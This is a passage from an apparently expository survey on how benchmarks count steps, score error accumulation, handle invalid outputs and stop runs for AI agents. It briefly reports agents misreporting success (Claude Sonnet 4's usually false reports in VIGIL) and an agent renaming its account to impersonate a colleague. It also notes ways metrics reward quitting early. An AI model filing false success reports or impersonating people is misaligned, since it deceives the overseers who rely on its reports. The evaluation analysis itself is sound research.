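What counts as a step is clear in GuessNum but less obvious for agents that use computers. *cua-speedrun* (2026) gives the example of an agent that clicks on a field, types some text and presses Enter. If the agent sends all three actions in one request, it has taken one step. If it sends them separately, it has taken three, although the computer ends up in the same state. *OpenGCUA* counts each call to the model as one step however many actions follow from it, so an agent that writes a short program to do its clicking can finish in very few steps.

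The reference step count also depends on what counts as a step. Abhyankar and colleagues counted the human steps for each OSWorld task twice, first treating every action as a step, then treating actions as one step if a person could carry them all out from the same screenshot. For tasks in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc, grouping actions reduced the average from 13.2 steps to 4.5. They then scored 16 agents with a measure that weights each success by the ratio of human steps to agent steps. The best agent scored 15.6% against the single-action reference and 9.6% against the grouped one, though the ranking of the agents hardly changed.

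Abhyankar and colleagues conclude from these scores that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary. They get the two figures by dividing the best agent's success rate, 41.4%, by each of its two scores. But steps spent on failed tasks also lower the scores, so the figures overstate how many extra steps the agent takes when it succeeds.

Retries can also make a run more expensive without adding steps. One of the agents that Abhyankar and colleagues timed makes four planning calls to its model at each step and repeats a call up to three times if it doesn't produce a valid plan. According to their cost analysis, a single step can contain 4 to 12 planning calls.

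The scores in the guessing game also depend on whether the evaluator counts retries. Suppose the software rejects agent A's second reply, "I guess 12", and asks again, then accepts a plain "12". If the evaluator ignores the rejected reply, A still has four steps, a cumulative gap of 5/16 and an adherence of 4/4. If the evaluator counts it as a step, A has five steps and an adherence of 4/5, and the cumulative gap rises to 8/16 because the gap is still 3/16 at that point. Ignoring retries is reasonable for an evaluator who wants to know how well A searches, but someone who pays for every reply would want to count them.

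Evaluators also differ in whether they count internal reasoning as a step. In *AutoGuide* (2024), agents doing simulated household chores can choose a "think" action, which changes nothing in the house, and they may take at most 50 actions per task. If think actions count toward that limit, an agent that plans carefully has fewer actions left for the chore. *UniACE* (2026) treats a full cycle of reasoning, action and observation as one step, so thinking before an action adds no steps. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* excludes reasoning, tool calls and retries from its count of actions in video games. When reasoning isn't counted, an agent can lower its step count by thinking longer before each move, and evaluators can detect the extra thinking only by measuring tokens or time.

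For teams of agents, *UniACE* adds up all the agents' steps but measures time from the start of the task to its end. If three agents work in parallel for ten steps each, they use 30 steps in total, but perhaps only as much time as one agent needs for ten.

### Averaging over episodes or over steps

When a benchmark combines many episodes into one score, the result for a ratio such as adherence depends on whether the evaluator averages the episodes' ratios or pools their steps. Suppose an agent follows the reference algorithm on both steps of a short episode and on 3 of the 18 steps of a long one. Its adherence is 1.00 in the first episode and 0.17 in the second, for an average of 0.58. Pooling the steps gives 5 of 20, or 0.25.

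Averaging by episode gives every task the same weight, which suits questions about performance on a typical task. Pooling gives longer episodes more weight and measures the share of all the agent's moves that were correct. Yang and colleagues average scores over test cases, and Arghal and colleagues average over runs and grids. *cua-speedrun* pools when it calculates how fast agents produce tokens, dividing total tokens by total time, so slow tasks count for more.

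Yang and colleagues also use a third method in a separate test, in which the reference algorithm corrects the model after every step. For each position k in the episode, they calculate

PSACC_k = cases in which the model follows the algorithm at step k / cases in which the algorithm needs at least k steps

and then take the average over all positions. This shows whether a model does worse at the tenth step than at the second, which a single average per episode would hide. The last positions can rest on few cases, however. In the depth-first task, a graph of eight nodes takes 7 moves if the nodes form a line with the start at one end, and 13 if they all branch off from the start. Only graphs that need 13 moves contribute to position 13, but it has the same weight in the average as position 1.

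An evaluator could also divide the cumulative gap by the number of steps to get the average gap per step. A, B and C would then score 0.08, 0.06 and 0.47. But averaging removes the penalty for taking longer. An agent that guesses 10 six times in a row has the same average gap, 1/16, as one that guesses 10 once, though its cumulative gap is six times as large.

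## Error accumulation: how one wrong step affects the rest

Errors can accumulate in two ways during an episode. An agent's mistake can lead it to make more mistakes, or the metric can keep counting an early gap until the end even though the agent plays well afterwards. Two more agents in the small guessing game, again with a target of 11, a range of 1 to 16 and a budget of six, show the difference.

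Agent E opens with 1, a poor guess, and then plays a perfect binary search with 9, 13 and 11. It finds the number on step 4, as agent A did, but its cumulative gap is 14/16, compared with 5/16 for A. The first guess added 10/16 to E's gap and caused no other mistake.

Agent F opens with 12. The answer is "lower", but F misreads it as "higher" and guesses 14 and then 13, which would be sensible if the number were above 12. The answer to 13 is "lower" again, which leaves no possible number above 12. F rechecks the answers, finds its mistake and searches the range from 1 to 11 with 6, 9 and 10. That uses up its budget, and F needed one more guess to reach the target.

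F's cumulative gap is also 14/16. The policy metric is therefore the same for a bad guess that affected nothing else and a misreading that spoiled the game. Only F's run shows error accumulation in the stricter sense, where a wrong step makes later steps more likely to be wrong.

### The independent-step model

The simplest model of a long task leaves this effect out. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p whatever happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, the chance of getting three right is p × p × p, and so on:

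P(success) = pⁿ

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate s: n = ln(s) / ln(p). For a success rate of one half, this gives about 7 steps for an agent that gets 90% of steps right, 69 at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. Small gains in accuracy on short tests can therefore correspond to large gains in the length of task an agent can finish.

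*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same idea to time instead of steps. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task. The essay recommends this model as a baseline because departures from it may hint at what agents are doing wrong, but it doesn't claim that the failure rate is exactly constant.

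*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared success rates across task lengths in 23,392 episodes from ten models. Average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. For most of the models, the drop from short to medium tasks was larger than it would be if errors at each step were independent, which the paper attributes to agents sticking with an early error. But success did not fall between long and very long tasks, which accumulating errors would not produce.

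### When the cost grows with the square of the length

The classic analysis of error accumulation comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. A program that learns to drive this way sees only the situations a good driver gets into. If a mistake takes it to the edge of the road, it has no examples to copy there, so another mistake becomes more likely. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total error can grow with the square of the episode's length.

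The argument needs only a sum. Let the episode have T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let the imitator err with probability ε at each step as long as it is in situations the expert would be in. In the worst case, one mistake makes that step and every later one cost 1. A mistake on the first step then costs T, a mistake on the second costs T − 1, and so on, so the expected extra cost is roughly

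ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

By Ross and Bagnell's theorem, an agent's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, where T is the number of steps in an episode and ε is the error rate. With an error rate of 1%, this limit is 4 for a 20-step episode and 16 for a 40-step episode. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be only 0.2 and 0.4.

In some problems, the number of mistakes does grow this way. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The program errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous item. When it has to rely on its own previous prediction, the paper's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 items instead of one.

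Their remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that first trains the learner on the expert's own runs. The learner then acts by itself, and the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these labels to the training data, retrains the learner and repeats the cycle. The learner now has examples of how to return from the edge of the road to the middle.

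For a learner trained this way, the extra cost is at most about uTε. Here ε is now the error rate in situations the learner itself gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with T².

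How badly errors accumulate depends on the task as well as the agent. In the game GuessNum, a wrong guess never widens the range of possible numbers, so an expert who took over after a bad guess would need at most about one extra guess. But if an agent deletes the wrong folder, even an expert may have no way to finish the task.

### Teacher guiding in AQA-Bench

Yang and colleagues expected errors to accumulate in their benchmark, so they added a test, called teacher guiding, that prevents this. After each reply, the evaluator replaces the model's answer with the one the reference algorithm would give, and the environment responds to the replacement. In their example, the model guesses 5 when the range is 0 to 8. The evaluator replaces the 5 with 4, and the environment responds that the number is smaller than 4. The model therefore always chooses its next step from a history without mistakes,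 however badly it plays.

The score in this mode is per-step accuracy (PSACC), averaged over all steps. In Ross and Bagnell's terms, it measures how often the model errs in situations the expert reaches. Their theorem shows why this score can poorly predict how the model performs on its own.

Guided scores are much higher than unguided ones. In GuessNum, GPT-4-Turbo had a per-step accuracy of 0.93 with guidance but an ACC, or adherence, of 0.46 without it. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 0.68 with guidance and 0.01 without it. These differences don't necessarily show damage from accumulated errors, because ACC apparently counts only the steps before the first deviation. It would be well below the per-step accuracy even if every step were independent.

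The independent-step model gives an idea of how far below. Step k counts only if the model gets that step and all earlier ones right, which has probability pᵏ. The expected share of n steps before the first deviation is therefore

(p + p² + … + pⁿ) / n

For 15 steps, an accuracy of 0.93 predicts 0.59, and 0.68 predicts 0.14. The same calculation works for the graph tasks, with 14 moves in the breadth-first task and between 7 and 13 in the depth-first task:

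| Task | Model | Guided accuracy per step | Predicted ACC | Actual ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuessNum | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| GuessNum | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Breadth-first | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Breadth-first | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Depth-first | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.62 to 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Depth-first | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.86 | 0.41 to 0.57 | 0.61 |

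Most of the difference between GPT-4-Turbo's two scores in GuessNum comes from how ACC is calculated. Both predictions for GuessNum are still too high, but mistakes that lead to more mistakes cannot explain the rest, because an unguided run has the same flawless history as a guided one until its first deviation. A more likely reason is that accuracy is uneven and lowest at the start. A wrong first guess reduces ACC to 0 for the whole episode but counts as only one wrong step in 15 in the guided average.

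The comparison is also rough because episodes vary in length. ACC divides by the number of steps the model took, which can be up to 20. If every GPT-4-Turbo run with a deviation had used all 20 steps, the prediction would fall to about 0.52, still above 0.46. Binary search also finds about half the numbers in the range in fewer than 15 guesses, so 15 steps is slightly too long for many episodes.

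The predictions are too low for the depth-first task. The model may make most of its mistakes on a few difficult graphs and follow the algorithm perfectly on the others. If mistakes were independent across steps, the same number of them would spoil more runs.

### A bad start

GPT-3.5-Turbo's ACC of 0.01 implies that at most 30% of its episodes began with a correct guess. An episode lasts at most 20 steps, so one with a correct first guess has an ACC of at least 1/20, or 0.05. An average that rounds to 0.01 is below 0.015, which is 30% of 0.05.

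Guidance can't help with the first guess, because there is no history to correct yet. To average 0.68 over the whole game, GPT-3.5-Turbo must therefore have matched binary search on about 70% or more of the later steps. The teacher's guesses probably helped by showing the method, since each one is the exact middle of the remaining range. A guided history has no mistakes and also provides worked examples, and the scores don't show which matters more.

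Help with the first steps can make up for some of the bad starts that Yang and colleagues noted in weak models. Giving small models a few correct steps from the same test case improved them substantially, while complete examples from other test cases sometimes made models worse. The depth-first scores are consistent with this. Llama2-7B-chat had an ACC of 0.24 without guidance, and the ten times larger Llama2-70B-chat had 0.44. With guidance, their per-step accuracies were 0.71 and 0.75.

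Some of that catching up is easier than it looks, because the only legal move at a dead end in a tree is to go back, and any model that makes legal moves will match the algorithm there. In an eight-node graph where seven nodes branch off from the start, 6 of the 13 moves are forced this way. Guidance also did little for Llama2-7B-chat in GuessNum, where no move is forced and the model's per-step accuracy was 0.06.

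Accuracy tends to rise over the first guided steps but sometimes falls towards the end. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing amount a model has to remember, such as the queue of nodes it has yet to visit in breadth-first search.

A good start also helps outside search problems. In *First-Step Advantage*, Jain, Miller and colleagues had a larger model guide smaller ones through mathematics problems. Models with 7 billion parameters improved by up to 24 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. With a correct start, the small models could often solve problems they would otherwise have got wrong.

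### Models that repeat their own mistakes

In ordinary runs, accuracy tends to fall as an episode goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports an average per-step accuracy of 0.58 in the first third of long runs and 0.44 in the last third. This drop contradicts a constant p, but it doesn't show that earlier mistakes caused it. Later steps may be harder, or the model may perform worse with a long history even when it contains no errors.

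Sinha and colleagues separated these explanations with a task that requires no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns whole numbers to common five-letter words. In each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A turn is scored as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

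Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, which is the effect of length alone. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this further drop self-conditioning and attribute it to the way language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, which makes them likely to add more mistakes to a text already full of them.

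Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, so increasing model size largely prevented accuracy from falling as tasks got longer. Errors in the history still lowered these models' accuracy. Asking models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results, because the checks used up space in the context and introduced new arithmetic errors. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better, but this is possible only when a task doesn't depend on older information.

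"Thinking" models, which are trained to reason at length before they answer, behaved differently. The accuracy of Qwen3 models in thinking mode stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer to those answers, which may be why the errors did not lower their accuracy.

Later work suggests that this immunity is limited. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight kinds of task, with a failed attempt already in context. The models' new solutions resembled the failed one and were more often wrong, though the effect was smaller for the strongest models. Labelling the attempt as incorrect generally did not remove the bias. A failed solution to the same problem may be harder to ignore than an old total in a long list of sums.

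The drop in performance also grows with the number of earlier mistakes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found a drop of 10% to 42% when models saw one previous mistake and 24% to 62% when they saw five. The mistakes were randomly chosen options from multiple-choice questions, so models could be drawn towards answers they would have been unlikely to choose themselves.

### Noticing and undoing mistakes

Failure on long tasks is not inevitable. In the formula pⁿ, every mistake is fatal, but GPT-4-Turbo deviated from binary search in at least half of its GuessNum runs and still finished at or very near the number. In many other tasks, an agent can notice and correct its mistakes.

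Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, measured how often agents recover from their own errors. Two language models annotated 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents on computers and websites, and three researchers checked every annotation. An error counted as recovered if the record of the run showed that the agent had removed it or worked around it. Agents recovered from 725 of the errors without outside help.

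On OSWorld, which tests desktop agents, the recovery rate was 54.8%, and the median recovery took two steps. On a set of web tasks, the rate was 32.8%, with a median of three steps. The two rates come from different agents, and the web records contained no screenshots, so some web recoveries may have been harder to confirm. A few recoveries took far longer, up to 78 steps, and agents limited to 20 or 30 steps would not have completed those.

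Newer models seem to recover more often. On the OSWorld tasks where all three models in the comparison made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of them, its successor Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%, and Kimi K2.5 from 52.7%. Small models can do much worse. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) found that Qwen3-8B corrected 18.7% of its wrong steps on two tests of tool use. It corrected every wrong step in only 14.2% of the runs that had any. They then trained models on runs that resumed from a saved point with a hint about the mistake, and average performance on both tests improved.

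In Duan and colleagues' data, agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none, and 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some. Runs with partial recovery did no better than runs with none partly because partial recovery requires at least two errors, while a run with no recovery may have just one. Easy tasks may also make both recovery and completion more likely, so the figures don't prove that recovery caused the higher completion rate.

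Agents often have the information they need to notice an error but fail to use it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model trace 95 failed runs by teams of agents back to the error that caused the failure. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something the agents had seen or written contradicted the error before the run ended, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These percentages cover only failed runs, so they don't measure how often agents catch errors in general.

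One case in the same paper shows how a single bad decision can use up a whole run. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited for a reply for the remaining 81 turns. Scoring each step would count nearly all of those turns as failures, although they all follow from the first few actions.

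*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves matching copies of the agent's history and its environment, so that the agent can return to an earlier point and try again with what it has learned. This raised success rates on long engineering tasks, but it can't undo some actions, such as sending an email. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 runs, and that in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

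Outside corrections can also do harm. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) replayed 1,864 runs about 82,000 times, each time inserting advice after a single step and letting the agent continue. The advice rescued some failed runs, but it also hurt successful ones. On AppWorld, a test in which agents write code to operate everyday apps, advice at a random step of a successful run lowered the average completion score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to 0.14 for one model and 0.32 for the other.

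### What guided scores measure

Teacher guiding measures how well a model performs a single step when all the earlier steps are correct. This helps show whether the model has learned an algorithm, and the per-step scores can show where in an episode its accuracy begins to drop. But a guided model's mistakes never affect later steps, because the teacher replaces each wrong answer in the history with the right one, and the environment acts on the right one.

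These two replacements have different effects when an evaluator makes them separately. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) saved 319 points at which an agent filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan, had entered a wrong value. Two other models then took over from each point, with 24 steps to continue. They measured recovery as the share of the next two or three unfinished entries that were correct at the end.

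A truthful note that named the mistake and gave the correct value raised recovery to 66%, compared with 51% for a neutral note of the same length. Another version altered the history to show that the agent had already entered the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one. Recovery fell from 50% to 44%. A history that shows an entry as already correct gives the model little reason to go back and fix it. The 24-step limit may have affected these results, since 71% of the runs reached it.

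An evaluator can measure recovery with the same design by starting the agent from a position that already contains an error and scoring what it does next. Guided runs cannot measure recovery because the teacher replaces each wrong step before the agent can act on it. Suppose a guided agent in the small game matches the teacher's guesses of 8 and 12, misreads the next answer as F did, and guesses 14. The teacher replaces 14 with 10, the agent finishes with 11, and its per-step accuracy is 3/4. It gets this score whether, without the correction, it would have noticed the contradiction two guesses later or kept guessing above 12 until its budget ran out.

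## Invalid outputs and the ways an episode ends

A single unreadable reply ended agent B's run, while agents C and F kept playing until their budgets ran out. An episode's length therefore depends on what ended it, and some endings reflect the test software or the evaluator more than the agent.

### Seven endings

| What ends the episode | Example | What it mainly reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The task is solved | A guess is correct and the game stops | The agent's ability |
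| The agent declares itself finished | It reports "success" | The agent's ability and its judgement of its own work |
| The agent gives up | It reports "fail" | The agent's judgement |
| Invalid output | It writes a sentence instead of a number | The agent, or the software that reads its replies |
| The step budget runs out | It is still searching at step 20 | The agent's speed and the evaluator's limit |
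| A software fault | The simulator crashes | The test software |
| The evaluator stops the run to save money | A program predicts failure | The evaluator's stopping rule |

An evaluator can usually rerun an episode that ended in a software fault, because a crash is weak evidence about the agent unless the agent caused it. Episodes that ended in other ways should be counted in the results, with a record of how each one ended.

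*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an early test of language models as agents, distinguishes completed runs from four kinds of failure. The model can exceed its context limit (the amount of text it can take in at once), use an invalid format, choose an invalid action, or reach the limit on rounds.

If an agent has only one command for stopping, an evaluator may not be able to tell from the record whether it finished or gave up. In VIGIL, the household test by Chen and colleagues, the agent's final report can be "success" or "fail", so the evaluator can tell the two apart. An agent that correctly reports "fail" still scores 0 on benchmark success.

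### Kinds of invalid output

A reply has an unreadable format if the software can't find an action in it. VIGIL accepts only a single object in JSON, a structured text format, so a plain sentence that names the right action is invalid. A forbidden action is readable but breaks the rules. In Knight Battle, a chess game in MTR-Bench, a model might try to move its knight to row 9 of a board with eight rows. A reply contains no answer if it is empty or breaks off before giving an action. Li and colleagues limit MTR-Bench runs to 15 turns partly because longer conversations often exceed a model's context limit, which cuts its output short.

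Format errors suggest that a model is bad at following instructions, while forbidden actions suggest that it has misunderstood the rules or lost track of the game. But format errors also depend on how strict the software is. For one MTR-Bench game, the pattern printed in the paper accepts "1,2,3" but not "1, 2, 3", although the instructions to the model show a space after each comma. If the code uses the same pattern, a model that follows the format in its instructions exactly will get an error. VIGIL's software is less strict and accepts "open" for the command "open_access".

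An allowed action is a valid output even if it fails. For example, a command that makes a robot walk into a table is valid, and the collision gives the agent information about the room.

### What the evaluator can do next

Suppose agent B, again with a budget of six steps, guesses 10, is told "higher", and then writes a sentence instead of a number. In one version, B recovers and guesses 13 and then 11, which is correct. In the other, B writes only sentences from then on.

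| Rule for invalid replies | B recovers | B never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| End the episode at once | Ends after 1 guess, unsolved | Ends after 1 guess, unsolved |
| Let B retry for free | Solved in 3 steps | Never ends, unless retries have their own limit |
| Reject the reply and charge a step | Solved in 4 steps | Ends after 6 steps, unsolved |
| Repeat B's last guess as a default action | Solved in 4 steps | Ends after 6 steps, unsolved |
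| Allow two faults, each costing a step | Solved in 4 steps | Ends after 4 steps, unsolved |

Ending the episode at once is the only one of these rules under which B loses the game because of a single sentence. It also saves the most money when an agent never recovers. Allowing a few faults is a compromise, but both versions of B then take four steps, and only the goal metric distinguishes the one that found the number.

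A default action must not solve the task for the agent. If the software guessed the middle of the remaining range after every invalid reply, an agent that never wrote a number would be credited with guesses of 8, 12, 10 and 11 and win in four steps. Teacher guiding makes such replacements on purpose, but its score counts only the model's own answers.

### Three protocols compared

AQA-Bench ends the run when a model gives an invalid output. In the easy version of Coin, Vicuna-7B averaged exactly 1.00 on both Err_min and Err_sum in all four sets of test cases. This suggests that its first reply was invalid every time, and that the evaluator recorded an error of 1 and stopped. If the run had continued with an error of 1 at each step, Err_sum would have reached 20. In hard mode, which uses the same prompt with a larger range, Vicuna-7B's scores are consistent with 30 valid guesses per episode,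 so a small change in the prompt may have been enough to fix its format.

Yang and colleagues don't say whether an invalid reply later in a run also adds 1 to Err_sum, but their hard-mode results suggest that it does. Four models in GuessNum have an Err_min of 0.49 and an Err_sum of 14.77, which fits 30 guesses near one end of the range, each with an average error of about 0.492. DeepSeek-LLM-7B has the same Err_min, but its Err_sum is only 6.42 in GuessNum and 1.98 in Coin. Eleven such guesses plus 1 come to 6.42, and two guesses plus 1 come to 1.98. Without the added 1, the nearest totals would be 6.40 (13 guesses) and 1.97 (four guesses). If invalid replies do add 1, agent B's Err_sum would be 17/16 instead of 1/16, still well below agent C's 45/16.

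MTR-Bench normally rejects an invalid reply, tells the model that it was invalid and continues. The reply still uses up one of the 15 turns, so a model can't prolong a run by making errors. Some games are stricter. An illegal move in Knight Battle counts as a loss, and so does hitting an obstacle in a maze game.

Li and colleagues also report an invalid rate, the share of turns that contain an invalid operation. It combines format errors with illegal moves, so it doesn't show which of the two needs fixing. Such a rate is still useful next to the success rate, because a model that fails on format may be able to solve the task with an interface that tolerates format errors.

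VIGIL limits the number of invalid actions, and the limit depends on the task. An agent that only has to say whether a microwave is open gets five steps and may make two invalid actions. An agent that first has to move an obstacle gets 40 steps and may make 12 invalid actions. Exceeding the limit ends the episode without a report, so benchmark success is 0. Across the eight kinds of task, the average budget is 21.5 steps and the average limit is about 6.9 invalid actions.

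### How common invalid outputs are

For eight mostly small models released in 2025 and 2026, Chen and colleagues give the share of VIGIL episodes that ended at the invalid-action limit:

| Model | Episodes ended by invalid actions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 98.8% | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, thinking | 69.3% | 8.5 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 67.2% | 14.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 58.1% | 13.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.1% | 14.6 |
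| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | 19.9% | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking | 18.0% | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, thinking | 12.6% | 8.6 |

Qwen3-VL-2B averaged 7.9 steps, which is what an agent would average if every reply were invalid, because a run ends at the first fault past a limit that averages 6.9. Claude Sonnet 4 had a similar average of 6.8 steps for a different reason. It filed a report in 92.3% of its episodes, and the report was usually false. Average run length therefore doesn't show whether a model fails to operate the interface or stops too soon.

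The rates are lower for larger models. Every VIGIL episode ends with a report, an exhausted budget or too many invalid actions, so subtracting the first two shares from 100% gives the third. Invalid actions ended about 7% of episodes for Qwen3-VL-32B and 6% for InternVL3.5-38B. For GPT-5.4, which filed a report in 89.5% of episodes, they ended at most 10.5%. These figures count only episodes that exceeded the limit on invalid actions, so they exclude invalid replies from which the agent recovered.

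InternVL3.5-38B was also blocked by obstacles about 12 times per episode. That is well above the average limit on invalid actions, so VIGIL apparently treats a blocked move as a valid action that failed.

Chen and colleagues left three of the eight models out of their main comparison because invalid actions or missing reports dominated the results. The exclusion makes sense in a study of how agents judge their own success, but someone who reads only the main table would underestimate how often small models fail to follow the required format.

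In MTR-Bench, smaller models also had higher invalid rates. Reasoning models had lower rates than other models, and distilled models (small models trained on a larger model's outputs) had higher rates than the originals. Li and colleagues suggest that distillation may make models less stable over several turns.

### Agents that stop on purpose

Ending an episode early can also be sensible, because an agent that keeps trying the same locked door wastes money, and a physical robot may damage something. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of making agents stop. The first adds an instruction to the prompt that lets the agent write "EXIT" when it has finished or no longer expects progress. The second asks the same model after every step whether the run should end, for example because the agent is repeating itself. The tests used four open models and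 more than 400 tasks in five environments, with a budget of 40 steps.

The benefit was measured as a drop in redundant steps, which are the steps an agent takes after it last completes a new subgoal. If an agent completes its third of four subgoals at step 12 and gives up at step 17, five steps were redundant. A solved task has no redundant steps, and if the agent completes no subgoal, every step is redundant.

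The cost is lost progress:

lost progress = max(progress without early exit − progress with early exit, 0)

An agent that stops at three of four subgoals, but would otherwise have completed the fourth, loses 25 percentage points. Three results with the separate check after each step show how much the balance varies:

| Model and environment | Success rate | Average steps | Redundant steps | Lost progress |
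|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, household tasks | 76.1% → 70.2% | 19.0 → 13.4 | 2.3 → 1.4 | 8.7 points |
| Mistral 24B, household tasks | 58.2% → 57.5% | 25.9 → 20.5 | 5.0 → 4.5 | 10.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, grid world | 41.1% → 16.1% | 27.1 → 6.6 | 8.2 → 1.6 | 30.5 points |

With early termination, Mistral 24B took about a fifth fewer steps and solved almost as many tasks. Llama 3.1 8B took three quarters fewer steps in the grid world, but mostly because it abandoned tasks on which it would have made progress. Llama's result would look like a great improvement if redundant steps were the only metric.

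Lost progress has its own bias, because it counts only the tasks that went worse. When Lu and colleagues combined the two methods, so that the agent had to confirm the check's decision to stop, Llama 3.1 70B's success rate on the household tasks rose from 76.1% to 80.6%, yet its lost progress was still 5.8 points. Some of that loss may be ordinary variation between runs, since an agent that did slightly better on half the tasks and slightly worse on the rest would also show a loss.

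Stopping is more useful if another agent can take over. Lu and colleagues let Mistral 24B hand unfinished household tasks to Llama 3.1 70B, which continued within the same 40 steps. Success improved by more than 10% over Mistral working alone. The stronger model solved 76.1% of these tasks by itself, so the main benefit of a handover is that the expensive model runs only on the hard cases.

### Evaluators that predict the result

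The evaluator may also want to stop early, because agent tests are expensive. One pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from GitHub, cost between $715 and $935 for three recent models. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost by predicting how a run will end. It trains two small classifiers on earlier runs by other agents, one to predict success and the other failure. The classifiers use signs such as repeated actions, failed tests and, where available, overlap with a known solution. When either classifier's confidence is high enough, the evaluator stops the run and records the prediction as the score.

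With a confidence threshold of 0.95, the method stopped 34.8% of runs on SWE-bench Verified, and 95.0% of its predictions were correct. It saved 26.0% of all steps and 32.7% of input tokens. The agents' success rates changed by an average of 1.1 percentage points, and 13 of the 16 agents kept their rank. A threshold of 0.75 saved 63.4% of steps, but the average change rose to 4.1 points.

The errors don't always cancel out. On Toolathlon, a test of tool use, only the failure classifier ever reached the recommended confidence threshold of 0.90 for stopping a run. It saved 23.0% of steps, but a wrong prediction of failure can only lower an agent's score. The average loss was 0.9 points, and the three top agents lost between 1.2 and 2.2. Strong agents lose more because they are more likely to recover when a run looks hopeless, and such a classifier can miss the kind of late recovery that Duan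 and colleagues recorded.

Even if the predicted outcome is correct, stopping an episode early leaves the evaluator without a usable step count. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that fixed a bug at step 23 with its only change to the source code, then kept testing until step 45. Stopping at step 23 would give the right success score and save about half the cost, but the recorded step count would be 23 instead of 45.

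## Why stopping early can look efficient

Agent B's invalid reply cost it the game but left it with a cumulative gap of 1/16, which looks more efficient than the 5/16 of agent A, who found the number. This reversal depends on three conditions:

1. Every step before the agent solves the task adds something to the sum.
2. An invalid reply ends the run, so the sum stops growing.
3. The evaluator charges nothing, or too little, for the steps the agent never took.

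If all three hold, an agent can lower its total by failing sooner, possibly to below the total of an agent that succeeds. How far they hold depends on the task and the evaluator.

### What each step costs

Both kinds of AQA-Bench task penalize every step before the solution, but by very different amounts. In GuessNum, a complete binary search receives a total penalty of 0.50, and an agent that quit after three perfect guesses would avoid only about 0.06 of it.

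In the breadth-first task, where lower scores are better, a perfect run through 15 nodes scores 6.07. An agent that quit after three perfect moves would score 2.40. Even an agent that never leaves the starting node can beat the perfect run if it stops within six steps, because it adds 14/15 per step and reaches only 5.60 after six.

No run that visits all 15 nodes can score below 6.07, so if a model's average is lower, at least some of its runs ended before visiting every node.

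### What ends a run

AQA-Bench ends a run at an invalid reply, whereas VIGIL, the household test by Chen and colleagues, allows several. Some recent benchmarks are as strict as AQA-Bench. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, ends the episode without a reminder if the model replies with text but no tool call, or if the server can't parse a tool call. It scores these runs from their final state and includes them in every average, so the goal score reflects the failures. A step count from the same runs would still make the model look quick.

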